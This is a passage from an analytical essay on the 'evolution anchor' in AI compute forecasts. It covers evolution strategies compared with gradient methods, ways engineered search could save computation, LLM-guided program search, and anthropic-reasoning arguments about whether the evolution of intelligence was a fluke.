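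Then Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported that ES could beat reinforcement learning at fine-tuning language models. They compared ES with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, and with GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and makes the above-average ones more likely. They tested seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a task that involves combining a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. ES used only 30 perturbations per update.

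For the same number of attempted questions, ES raised accuracy by an average of 36 percentage points, compared with 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO. It usually needed less than a fifth as many samples as reinforcement learning to reach the same accuracy. The team tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model but used a single set of settings for ES, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour ES.

Part of the explanation is that reinforcement learning did so badly. The smallest model initially solved 0.1% of the problems. GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model already produces, so it had very few to learn from and reached at most 0.5%, while ES reached 14.4%. Results like this reflect the difficulty of learning from rare rewards more than the value of a gradient.

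Gan and Isola's formulas give 2 FLOP per parameter for each piece of text under ES, 8 under GRPO and 14 under PPO. If ES needed a fifth as many samples as GRPO, it would therefore use a twentieth as many FLOP.

Sarkar and colleagues held hardware and elapsed time equal instead. On Countdown, EGGROLL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 35% accuracy, while GRPO reached 23%. The graphics processor ran 1,024 attempts at once with EGGROLL and 64 with GRPO. If every update used a full batch, EGGROLL made nearly 11 times as many attempts and used 2.7 times as much FLOP. In a test with a larger model, EGGROLL also beat GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, making about 24 times as many attempts if every update again used a full batch.

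The table gives the resources that ES used relative to the gradient method in each comparison. The FLOP figures are estimates from the published numbers.

| Comparison | Samples | Total FLOP | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch: Atari, Salimans and colleagues | 3–10 times | 1–3 times | As little as 1 hour against 1 day |
| From scratch: MNIST, Zhang and colleagues | Same pictures | 3,300 times | Not compared |
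| From scratch: text, Sarkar and colleagues | Same text | Perhaps 20,000 times | 180 times (GPU-hours) |
| Pretrained: Countdown, Qiu and colleagues | Under 1/5 | About 1/20 | Not compared |
| Pretrained: Countdown, Sarkar and colleagues | 11 times | 3 times | Equal |
| Pretrained: GSM8K, Sarkar and colleagues | 24 times | 6 times | Equal |

ES is hundreds or thousands of times less efficient in the two rows where its competitor had an exact gradient. In the other rows, both methods learned from rewards, and their efficiency was fairly close. No row compares ES with exact gradients on a pretrained model, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement comes from pretraining and how much from a weaker competitor.

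EGGROLL is still improving. Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* that the method's simplified perturbations add only 0.1% to the random error of the estimate in a layer of width 4,096. They also found a way to test each direction once instead of twice. Their version did better in eleven of fourteen fine-tuning experiments of equal elapsed time, and was never significantly worse.

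### How can 30 perturbations be enough?

The correlation between an ES estimate from 30 perturbations and the gradient of a model with seven billion parameters should be less than 0.01%. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, explain why the model improves anyway. They divide each update into a useful part, along the gradient, and a sideways part at right angles to it. In the simplest case, with N perturbations and a step size of α, the average sizes are:

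- useful movement: α
- sideways movement: α × √((d − 1)/N)

For their model, the parameters move about 15,000 units sideways for every unit in the useful direction. More perturbations reduce the sideways movement but leave the useful part unchanged. The expected improvement is then roughly:

α × (slope) − (α²/2N) × (sum of the curvatures)

If most directions are nearly flat, the sum of the curvatures is small. Then 30 perturbations are enough to make the second term negligible, and a larger population hardly helps. Dailey and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles, and the improvement per update leveled off at around 30 perturbations. The effective dimension matters here too. More parameters make the estimate less accurate, but errors in nearly flat directions have little effect.

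The formula assumes short steps, but with an exact gradient it would often be safe to take longer ones, so 30 forward passes may not be as good as an exact gradient.

For much of the training, every one of the 30 perturbed models did worse than the unperturbed one, but the updates kept improving it. In a space with so many dimensions, all the perturbations have nearly the same length, so they all lose about the same amount to curvature. The remaining differences still indicate which directions are better. The researchers also tried moving a short distance towards only the best of the 30, which worked, but significantly less well than pooling all of them.

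Model size doesn't predict the necessary population the way the bowl suggests. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on GSM8K. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, began to get worse with 8 or 16 perturbations per update and needed at least 32. Models three and six times as large had much less trouble with 16.

MeZO can use a single direction partly because of the type of score it uses. Its score is the model's error in predicting text, which changes a little with every change to the parameters. If the score is only the number of right answers, two perturbed models will often tie. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes much of the failure of small populations to the common practice of rescaling the scores after each round. With only two models, any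 difference in score is rescaled to +1 and −1, so a negligible difference moves the parameters as far as a large one.

Critics think the sideways movement is a bigger problem than these results suggest. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that it makes direct ES ineffective and unstable for large language models, and recommends searching a much smaller space that contains directions relevant to the task. Its geometric argument agrees with Dailey's, and the dispute is about whether the other directions are flat enough to ignore. The successful fine-tuning experiments suggest that they often are, at least for the trained task.

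They may not be flat for everything else the model can do. Abdi and colleagues, in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), found that ES competed well with GRPO on a new task but steadily damaged an older skill. The model's parameters drifted about 1,000 times further under ES than under GRPO in the same number of updates. But when Qiu and colleagues had earlier trained a model to give shorter answers, ES changed its general behaviour less than GRPO did. The two experiments used different tasks and models, and it isn't clear which result is more typical.

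### How far do these results apply to natural selection?

The comparisons of training from scratch are the most relevant to the evolution anchor, because evolution didn't start with a pretrained brain and language models do most of their learning from text with exact gradients.

If natural selection were as inefficient as EGGROLL was at learning text, where it took 180 times as many GPU-hours as gradient descent, then gradient descent would need about 6×10^38 FLOP to do what took evolution 10^41. If the penalty instead grew in proportion to the number of synapses in the human brain, which is at least 10^14, gradient descent would need 10^27 FLOP or less. We can't tell from the experiments which estimate is closer, because nobody knows the effective dimension of the problem that evolution solved. Natural selection also differs from evolution strategies in ways that could raise or lower the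 estimate.

One difference is how natural selection combines information from different individuals. As Zhang and colleagues point out, nature doesn't merge hundreds or thousands of offspring into a single new parent. An asexual species is more like the experiment that followed the best of 30 perturbations, because each surviving line carries only its own mutations. Sex brings natural selection closer to pooling information. The ES update weights each perturbation by its score, so it measures how the perturbations vary together with success. Selection in a sexual population does the same kind of calculation across many animals, changing how common each gene is according to how the gene varies together with reproductive success. The gene pool corresponds to the single parent in ES. The resemblance is weaker when genes depend on one another, or when they sit close together on a chromosome and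 parents tend to pass them on together.

Natural populations are also much larger than 30, and most of the differences between two animals are old mutations that have been through many generations of selection, which has removed many of the worst. ES draws new random perturbations for each update and then discards them. But an engineer can give every perturbed network the same test, while two animals face different weather, predators and luck, so an animal's reproductive success is a much noisier measure of its genes.

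The largest difference between ES and biological evolution is probably the genetic encoding. ES perturbs each connection in a network separately, whereas a mutation acts through the brain's development and can alter millions of connections together. At most about 4.5×10^8 letters of the human genome are under detectable selection, far fewer than the brain has synapses. Dividing 10^41 FLOP by that number gives about 2×10^32 FLOP, and the effective dimension could be lower still. Some engineers have copied the idea. Zhang and colleagues mention HyperNEAT, an older method that evolved networks with more than 100,000 connections by evolving a compact description of them.

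An indirect encoding also means that natural selection and ES were searching for different things. In these experiments, the researchers supplied a network and a scoring rule, and ES adjusted the finished network's parameters. Genes set up a brain that adjusts its own connections during life. Evolution had to find the brain's layout and learning rules as well as any useful starting values, whereas gradient descent starts with a layout and a learning rule people have already worked out.

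## Why might engineered search need far less computation than evolution?

Gradient descent gives engineers an advantage over any search that uses only scores. Engineers would have several other advantages even if they bred artificial brains by mutation and selection. Shulman and Bostrom list ways in which natural selection is inefficient at producing intelligence, and they think an engineer could avoid these inefficiencies fairly easily.

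### Selecting for intelligence

How many offspring an animal leaves depends on much more than its brain. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even an environment where cleverness helps may not select for it, because a better brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Selection is weaker still in a dangerous environment, because an animal that will probably die young has little time to benefit from learning well. Improvements in learning therefore spread slowly, which delays later improvements that depend on them.

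An engineer could give every candidate an intelligence test and breed from the best. A standard result from animal breeding suggests how much computation this might save. For a given strength of selection, a trait improves in proportion to the correlation between an individual's inherited ability and its reproductive success. If inherited differences in brains explain 1% of the variation in reproductive success, the correlation is 0.1, and selecting with a perfect test would improve brains ten times as fast. If they explain 0.01%, the correlation is 0.01, and brains would improve a hundred times as fast.

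That is a modest saving, but it assumes that better brains were an advantage at all. In many species they probably weren't, and an engineer could save far more by abandoning those lineages. Scott Alexander wrote in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that the evolution of Australia's marsupials surely wasn't necessary for human intelligence. The earlier estimate for human ancestors alone was about 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of Cotra's total. Engineers wouldn't know in advance which lineage to keep, but they could stop simulating one that had made no progress for a long time.

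Engineers can also leave out immune systems. Parasites and their hosts' defences keep evolving in response to each other, which takes a lot of selection and does nothing for intelligence. The search would have to run an animal's brain until it died, even if it died of an infection, so removing disease would reduce the number of brains to run. This reduction overlaps with the one from the intelligence test, because disease is one reason brains and reproductive success are so weakly correlated.

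Skipping cell biology hardly lowers the evolution anchor of 10^41, because Cotra's count already leaves out the billions of years before neurons. Avoiding recurring lethal mutations, another inefficiency on Shulman and Bostrom's list, hardly lowers it either, because an embryo that dies before it grows a nervous system adds nothing to the total. Both savings would help someone rerunning evolution from the first cells.

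### Grading the tasks and escaping dead ends

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that engineers could guide the search with a series of intelligence tests that get harder by small steps. Rewarding partial progress in this way can greatly shorten a search. For example, a lock with twelve dials of ten digits has 10^12 combinations, and a thief may have to try them all if it opens only when every dial is right. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, 120 tries are enough. In the Avida experiments, the hardest operation evolved only when easier ones also earned rewards.

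The lock example exaggerates the engineer's advantage over evolution, which also rewards many partial steps. A patch of light-sensitive cells, for example, is useful long before it becomes an eye. Graded tasks help most where there is a long gap between one useful step and the next, and nobody knows how many such gaps there were on the way to human intelligence. To design these tasks, the engineer also has to know which steps to reward.

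Natural selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse even though a better design exists. One of the nerves to a giraffe's larynx runs down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and comes back up, a detour of several metres. The route was direct in the giraffe's fish-like ancestors. No small mutation has restored a direct route, but an engineer would notice the detour and move the nerve.

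When an evolutionary search gets stuck, the person running it can raise the mutation rate, temporarily protect unusual designs from competition, or restart from a different point. This saves the computation the search would otherwise have used while stuck. The saving is hard to estimate because the search might have stayed stuck for a few generations or forever.

### Making each trial cheaper

Cotra's total includes everything an animal's brain does between birth and death. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a good test could measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations. If nematodes live for two weeks, a five-minute test would take about 1/4,000 of the computation needed to simulate a whole life. Testing all of Cotra's nematodes this way would lower the total to about 2.5×10^37 FLOP. For a human brain, replacing 32 years of life with a one-hour test would reduce the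 computation by more than five orders of magnitude.

But a short test measures only what a brain can already do. A newborn would fail an hour-long reasoning test however intelligent it was going to become, because people need years of learning before they can reason well. An engineer would have to let each candidate learn before testing it, or find early signs that it will succeed. AI companies use early signs when they predict how well a large model will perform by extrapolating from a series of small ones.

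Running each brain might also take less computation. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky notes that a typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so brains have to do many things in parallel that a chip could do one after another. A fast serial computer can imitate a slow parallel one, but the reverse isn't generally true. He is therefore confident that people who really understood intelligence could match a human mind with fewer FLOP/s than the brain puts to good use.

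Cotra assumed the opposite. After comparing evolved systems with engineered ones, she guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as many FLOP/s as the brain. AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn adapted her model in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) and guessed about a third as many. The two guesses differ by a factor of about 30, which is small compared with the other possible savings.

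### Keeping what the search has learned

Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but an engineer can copy a trained network's parameters and use them as the starting point for the next version.

Suppose an engineer tries 1,000 versions of a human-sized brain, and each needs 10^24 FLOP to learn from scratch, for a total of 10^27 FLOP. If each later version instead starts with the previous one's parameters and needs only 1% as much computation to adapt, the total falls to about 10^25 FLOP. This works only when the new design resembles the old one, because parameters that suited one layout may be useless in another.

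Many copies of a network can also process different data at the same time and pool what they learn. Hobbhahn argues that humans learn inefficiently by comparison, since a person gets only one lifetime of experience and can't divide the work among several brains. He expects that human brains are bigger than they would need to be with more data, because the extra size helps them learn from less.

Shulman and Bostrom also argue that different mutations often have similar effects, but natural selection has no record of past failures that could be used to predict the next one. As Watson and Szathmáry argued, the evolution of development can make useful variations more likely, but only indirectly. A search program can store the result of every trial and use those results to choose what to try next.

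Engineers also start with what other people know, which Hobbhahn thinks lets machine learning "skip" large parts of evolution. In 1980, for example, Kunihiko Fukushima designed an image-recognition network whose layers imitated the arrangement of cells in the visual cortex of cats. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that arrangement, but Fukushima could copy the general idea from published neuroscience. Later image-recognition networks used a similar structure.

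### How many orders of magnitude?

Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether all these improvements would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Those savings would reduce Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16.

The last of these is implausibly low. A human brain performs 10^16 FLOP in ten seconds on Cotra's figures, and a search for intelligence has to run its candidates for longer than that. But Shulman and Bostrom were subtracting from a range that went up to 10^44 FLOP/s for a year, or more than 10^51 FLOP, and they thought a rerun of evolution might need savings of up to 30 orders of magnitude to become feasible. An estimate that starts from 10^41 FLOP already includes some of those savings because it uses a simpler model of the brain.

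Multiplying separate estimates of each saving would also overstate the total, because some of the savings overlap. For instance, a short test and inherited parameters both avoid the computation needed for a lifetime of learning, so an engineer who uses one has less to gain from the other.

Ahuja and Schmidt list the inefficiency of evolutionary algorithms in their table of criticisms of the anchor. They mark its effect as "downwards" but do not quantify it, and report only that Hobbhahn lowered the anchor's weight to 3%.

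Hobbhahn considered the anchor "a bit implausible", mainly because gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms and because engineers can use human knowledge. He therefore cut Cotra's 10% weight to 3% in his best guess. He gave it 5% in a separate estimate that he calls his independent impression, which also allows for wars, pandemics and other things outside the model.

The reweighting had a limited effect on Hobbhahn's forecast. His median for when transformative AI would be affordable was 2036, compared with about 2052 for Cotra. Applying all of his best-guess weights to Cotra's median for each anchor lowers the average requirement by slightly less than one order of magnitude. At the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra's assumptions implied, this explains about a year and a half of the difference. Most of the rest came from his assumptions that algorithms would improve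 faster and that a model could use fewer FLOP/s.

His weights add up to 90%, like Cotra's. He made it much less likely that training would take about as much computation as evolution, but he left the same 10% for requirements beyond all six anchors. So he rejected the evolution anchor as an estimate but apparently did not object to it as an upper bound.

### Language models that propose mutations

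In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, mutations are random, and most do nothing useful. Since 2023, researchers have built programs in which a language model proposes the changes instead. The model reads some of the best solutions so far and writes a new one, which a separate program scores. High-scoring solutions go into later prompts.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, was an early success. It searched for short computer programs that construct solutions to mathematical problems. One was the cap set problem, which asks how many points you can choose from a grid in several dimensions without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. A run typically used about a million samples from its language model. FunSearch kept separate populations of programs and regularly replaced the weaker populations,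 which made it less likely to get stuck.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, needed only thousands of samples and could edit programs hundreds of lines long. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. It also sped up part of the software for training Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%. Hobbhahn had argued that Cotra's forecast left out this kind of feedback, in which AI reduces the resources needed to develop more AI.

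Later systems have used even fewer trials. In September 2025, Sakana AI reported that its ShinkaEvolve system had improved on AlphaEvolve's solution to the problem of packing 26 circles into a square after evaluating about 150 programs. ThetaEvolve, released the same year, keeps training the language model during the search, so the model's parameters retain some of what the search has discovered.

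These numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 10^31 nematodes that would have lived under Cotra's assumptions. But the programs were solving much easier problems than evolution did, and each problem had a quick and reliable way to score an answer, which we don't have for general intelligence.

The trial counts also leave out the computation used to train the language model. If a model has 100 billion parameters and writes 1,000 words or parts of words for each proposal, a million proposals take about 2×10^20 FLOP. Training such a model might take 10^25 FLOP, or 50,000 times as much. The approach saves computation overall only because people can use the same trained model for many searches. This approach is good evidence that knowledge can replace an enormous number of blind trials, but acquiring that knowledge also takes computation.

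### What current models show

The largest published estimate of training compute is about 5×10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. By Cotra's estimates, all the nervous systems on Earth perform that much computation in 50 seconds, and the evolutionary total is 200 trillion times the Grok 4 figure.

No one has published an estimate of the computation used for the leading closed models of 2026. Even if one of them took 100 times as much computation as Grok 4, that would still be 12 orders of magnitude less than 10^41.

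Better algorithms account for only a small part of the gap. Cotra's anchor assumes 2020 methods, and the effectiveness of each FLOP has since roughly tripled every year because of better algorithms, according to the figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. At that rate, after five years, Grok 4's training would be equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, still 12 orders of magnitude below the anchor.

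Models trained with relatively little computation can already do a great deal. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In May 2026, it put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more on mostly software tasks, the limit of what its tests can reliably measure. Open-ended research seems harder. Kirgis and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AI agents had done all the engineering in two unpublished research projects, but the projects' researchers rejected both results.

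Like AlphaStar, these models suggest that engineers get far more capability from each FLOP than natural selection did. One critic, replying to a question Erdil had posted online, argued that the success of deep learning refutes the evolution anchor and seriously weakens Cotra's whole report. The critic thought forecasters should choose the simplest model that fits the history of AI, such as one comparing each AI system with a part of the brain that does a similar job.

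Erdil replied that he was using evolution's computation as an upper bound, which success with less computation doesn't refute. He also thought that the growth in training compute by six or seven orders of magnitude over the previous decade was not strong evidence against general intelligence requiring around 10^40 FLOP.

Erdil is right about the bound, but the estimate does look bad, as the critic says, and it looks worse now than it did during their exchange. The last step to transformative AI could still need vastly more computation than everything before it, but you would need a separate reason to expect that step to take about as much as evolution did.

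Current models have a large advantage that evolution lacked, because they learn from human writing. If ten billion people contributed to that writing and the culture behind it, and each brain performed 10^24 FLOP, the total is about 10^34 FLOP, or 20 million times as much as Grok 4's training. Evolution produced the writers' brains, so a model trained on their work also benefits from the search whose computation the anchor estimates.

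Forecasts don't need to discount the models for this help, because the text already exists and companies don't have to repeat the evolution of the people who wrote it. But if a language model writes good software after 5×10^26 FLOP of training, that isn't evidence that a search could produce intelligence from scratch with that much computation. Human writing may also be less useful for learning skills that people rarely write down.

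People still disagree about whether today's methods will produce transformative AI without much more computation. In 2022, Hobbhahn thought that even a model like GPT-5 might be transformative, though this wasn't his median estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed so far. That is only weak evidence against his view, because he allowed up to four years for such a model to affect the economy.

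Alexander wrote in 2026 that most forecasts for human-level AI ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expected current methods to fail. They could be right, but if transformative AI arrives in the next few years, its training will almost certainly have used many orders of magnitude less computation than evolution did.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

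Yudkowsky thinks the comparison with evolution was never useful. In an imaginary conversation in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, set around 2006, somebody calculates that evolution used about 10^43 operations and concludes that human-level AI is far away. Yudkowsky answers that evolution and human programmers use computation so differently that the total is no guide to how much the programmers will need. He points out that the human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts.

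Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answered that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if power behaved as computation does, for example if AI improved systematically as it used more power and became roughly as capable as an insect at about the power an insect uses. He accepted that people could reasonably dispute 10^43 as a median estimate, but thought it was clearly relevant because humans can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did.

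In the discussion that followed, one reader suggested that Yudkowsky would accept the computation needed for a sufficiently detailed rerun of evolution as an upper bound, but would consider it too large to matter for forecasts. Karnofsky disagreed, because under Cotra's model transformative AI had about a 50% chance of arriving this century even if the evolution anchor was correct. She assumed that computers would get cheaper, budgets would grow and algorithms would improve.

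Another reader made what may be the best version of Yudkowsky's case. Programmers often make an algorithm ten times faster by refining it, but almost never ten billion times faster. A speedup that large usually means they have switched to a different kind of algorithm, so the computation the old one needed is a poor guide to how much the new one needs. On this view, it would make no practical difference if evolution had used 10^70 operations.

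This is a convincing objection to using evolution's total as an estimate, especially now that the gap with current models is so large, but a less convincing one to using it as an upper bound. Someone who has no idea whether AI needs 10^30 FLOP or 10^60 would learn something from good evidence that 10^41 is enough. If the bound were 10^70 instead, far more than people could afford this century, that person would have less reason to expect transformative AI by 2100.

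Yudkowsky also challenged the bound more directly. He doubted that existing methods could produce human-level intelligence with any realistic amount of computation, and in 2021 he suspected that a scaled-up GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something not too different from GPT-3 was a strong contender, given enough computation and decades of further innovation. Progress since then favours Karnofsky on this point. Companies have changed how they train models and let them reason for longer before answering, but Alexander doesn't think these changes amount to the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected.

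## Could the evolution of intelligence have been a fluke?

Using 10^41 FLOP as an upper bound assumes that a search as large as the one on Earth usually produces human-level intelligence. The only evidence of success is from our own planet, and we couldn't have found ourselves on a planet where the search had failed.

### Why every civilisation finds that evolution worked

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain observers. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Observer selection effects* gives the example of your own ancestors. They form an unbroken chain back to the first cells and survived at least five mass extinctions, although 99.9% of all species have died out. Nobody is descended from a lineage that died out, so your ancestors' survival doesn't show that lineages usually survive.

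As Shulman and Bostrom warned, we can't infer from evolution's success on Earth whether intelligence is hard to evolve. Human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life in their non-hard scenario, but on only one in 10^1000 in their hard scenario.

The physicist Brandon Carter (1983) had earlier made the general point that our position in the universe need not be central but is "necessarily privileged to some extent", because we can exist only under special conditions.

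The bias doesn't apply to everything that evolved. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence*, compares intelligence with the sonar of bats and dolphins. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so finding it here is good evidence that it isn't extremely hard. Finding intelligence here doesn't give us the same evidence, because we would have found it however hard it was to evolve.

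### How luck would change the total

If one rerun of evolution has a probability p of producing human-level intelligence, it takes 1/p reruns on average to get one success. Erdil, whose energy calculation gave a total of 10^45 FLOP, raised this problem in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*. He suggested multiplying the total by 1/p, and worried that the estimate might be worthless because we can't rule out a tiny p. Applied to Cotra's total, the multiplication gives:

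| Chance that one rerun succeeds | Average computation needed (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Nearly certain | 10^41 |
| 1 in 10 | 10^42 |
| 1 in a million | 10^47 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10^51 |
| 1 in 10^1000 | 10^1041 |

If evolution had a one in ten chance of producing intelligence, that would hardly matter, given how uncertain the total already is, but a one in a million chance would raise the requirement beyond any amount of computation Cotra expected people to be able to afford this century.

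It also matters when the luck happened. A planet where life never begins, or never gets past bacteria, has no nervous systems and so adds nothing to a count of neural computation. So only luck in the origin or design of nervous systems, or in what happened afterwards, could undermine Cotra's total. Erdil made a similar point in the discussion of his question, arguing that if all the luck was in an early step such as the origin of life, AI researchers have in effect already got past it, since they start with working computers.

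One reader thought that multiplying by 1/p was too pessimistic. Running N separate searches and keeping the best result is usually much less useful than running one search N times as long, so a longer search might make up for bad luck with much less than N times the computation. Erdil agreed, but replied that N could be arbitrarily large in an infinite universe, so even a multiplier growing as slowly as the logarithm of the logarithm of N would have no upper limit. That is true, but with base-10 logarithms, such a multiplier would be only 3 for N = 10^1000. How much a fluke would weaken the anchor depends heavily on how well extra computation can substitute for luck, which nobody knows.

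Another reader wondered whether the chance that evolution was lucky might cancel out the chance that it was unlucky. That would be reasonable without the selection effect. But if luck was bad enough on a planet, nobody evolved there to make an estimate, so planets where someone does make an estimate had better luck than average.

### God's Coin Toss

To get any further, we need a rule for reasoning from the fact that we exist. Philosophers disagree about which rule to use, and Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main candidates with a thought experiment.

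God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and then discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as part of. Suppose the class is everyone in the rooms. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because somebody like you would exist in both cases. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1% of people are. Finding yourself in one of those ten rooms is 100 times more likely after heads, so it raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about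 99%.

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so before you see your number, the probability of tails is 100/101. Learning that you're in one of the first ten rooms brings it back to 1/2, because ten people would be in those rooms either way.

| Rule | Probability of heads before seeing the room number | Probability after |
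|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

### SIA makes intelligence look easy

To apply SIA, you start with your ordinary probabilities for possible worlds. You then multiply each by the number of observers in that world whose situation looks exactly like yours, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

If you start out equally confident in the hard and non-hard scenarios, SIA makes the non-hard one about 10^1000 times as likely, because it would produce that many times more civilisations like ours. Ordinary evidence could hardly change this conclusion. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured the hard scenario by a factor of 10^24, the odds would still be 10^976 to 1 in favour of the non-hard one.

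But SIA doesn't imply that intelligence is as easy to evolve as possible. It favours hypotheses on which there are more observers in our situation, and our planet took about 4.5 billion years to produce us. If evolution usually took far less time, there would be more civilisations in total but fewer that arose as late as ours. Shulman and Bostrom think this might favour a middling difficulty, with intelligence evolving fairly reliably but typically taking several billion years.

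We also see no sign of aliens. If civilisations were common and spread between the stars, one of them might have settled the Earth before humans evolved. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever prevents this the Great Filter. It could come before intelligence, if intelligence rarely evolves, or after it, if interstellar travel is impossible or civilisations destroy themselves first. SIA strongly favours a late filter, because this allows many more civilisations like ours. Even someone who initially gave a late filter a probability of 0.1% would end up thinking it more likely than an early one.

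Shulman and Bostrom mention an awkward consequence that the researcher Katja Grace drew from this. Advanced AI might be better than people at overcoming the obstacles to interstellar travel, so if SIA implies that nobody overcomes them, it also gives us some reason to doubt that anyone builds such AI.

The simulation argument complicates things further. If computers can run conscious simulations of people, advanced civilisations might simulate far more people with our experiences than evolution produces directly. SIA would then make it very likely that we are simulated, and would favour worlds in which civilisations are common enough to use most of the available resources for simulations. Beyond that point, more civilisations would not mean more simulated people, since they would be dividing up the same resources.

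SIA therefore can't distinguish well between intelligence evolving around almost every star and evolving only a few times per galaxy. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so a few times per galaxy could mean intelligence evolving around one star in tens of billions. In the worst case, most stars have a planet with animals and all the luck came later, which would raise the anchor to more than 10^51 FLOP. SIA may rule out odds of one in 10^1000, but it still allows for enough luck to invalidate the upper bound.

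### Objections to both rules

The usual objection to SIA is that it settles questions about the world without empirical evidence. Bostrom illustrated this with a thought experiment about a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between them when the philosopher tells them not to bother, because SIA already favours the theory with more observers by a trillion to one.

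*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* (Turchin, 2020) applies the same reasoning to whether life can travel between stars. A universe where it can might have a billion times as many civilisations, so we probably live in one. Turchin sees this as an argument against the idea that life is rare because it seldom begins, since life that began once could spread to billions of planets. Someone who distrusts SIA could instead treat it as an argument against SIA, because the conclusion that life spreads between stars was drawn without any evidence about microbes.

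The problem is worse when infinities are involved, because if you give any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA raises that probability to 1. SIA is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires an estimate of how many observers each possible universe contains. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (2021) calls finding a good model of that number "probably hopeless".

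SIA does have arguments in its favour, including one from collective betting that Shulman mentions. In God's Coin Toss, suppose everyone bets a pound on tails, at even odds, before seeing their room number. After tails, a thousand people win, whereas only ten lose after heads, so the group gains £495 on average. This may only be a reason to bet as if tails were more likely, rather than to believe that it is, because more people collect when the coin lands tails. In *Is Many Likelier than Few*, Ćirković examined several arguments for SIA and judged them flawed or at best inconclusive.

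Ćirković describes SIA as an attempt to escape the Doomsday Argument, a disturbing consequence of SSA. *Forecast for the Next Eon* explains the argument with two urns, one containing ten numbered balls and the other a million. Suppose you draw number 7 from one of the urns. That draw is 100,000 times more likely from the urn with ten balls. The argument applies the same reasoning to all the humans who will ever live, numbered in order of birth. Your fairly low number is then evidence that there won't be many more people after you. Many people find it hard to believe that they can learn this from their place in the birth order. SIA removes the conclusion because it favours a large total population by exactly as much as the birth number counts against it.

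SSA also depends on the choice of reference class. If the class includes only people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 1/2 instead of rising to 100/101. There is no generally accepted way to choose the class. Shulman's version of SSA for this problem treats the Earth as a random sample from planets with civilisations, which is at least a natural class for questions about how civilisations arise.

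Under this version, the Earth's success in producing intelligence is no evidence of how hard that was, since every planet in the sample succeeded. But other facts about the Earth are still informative. If you start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% or on 100% of planets with civilisations, finding it here makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first. So we need evidence about intelligence that our own existence didn't guarantee.

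### Clever animals outside the human line

Our existence requires that intelligence evolved once, among our ancestors, but not that crows make tools or octopuses solve puzzles. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), convergent evolution, in which an ability evolves separately in different groups, is good evidence that the ability isn't extremely hard to evolve.

Octopuses are the most distant example. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system, which Shulman and Bostrom say lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved good memories, the ability to use tools, and more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have. Crows and ravens separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and elephants about 100 million years ago. An untrained crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook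 to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

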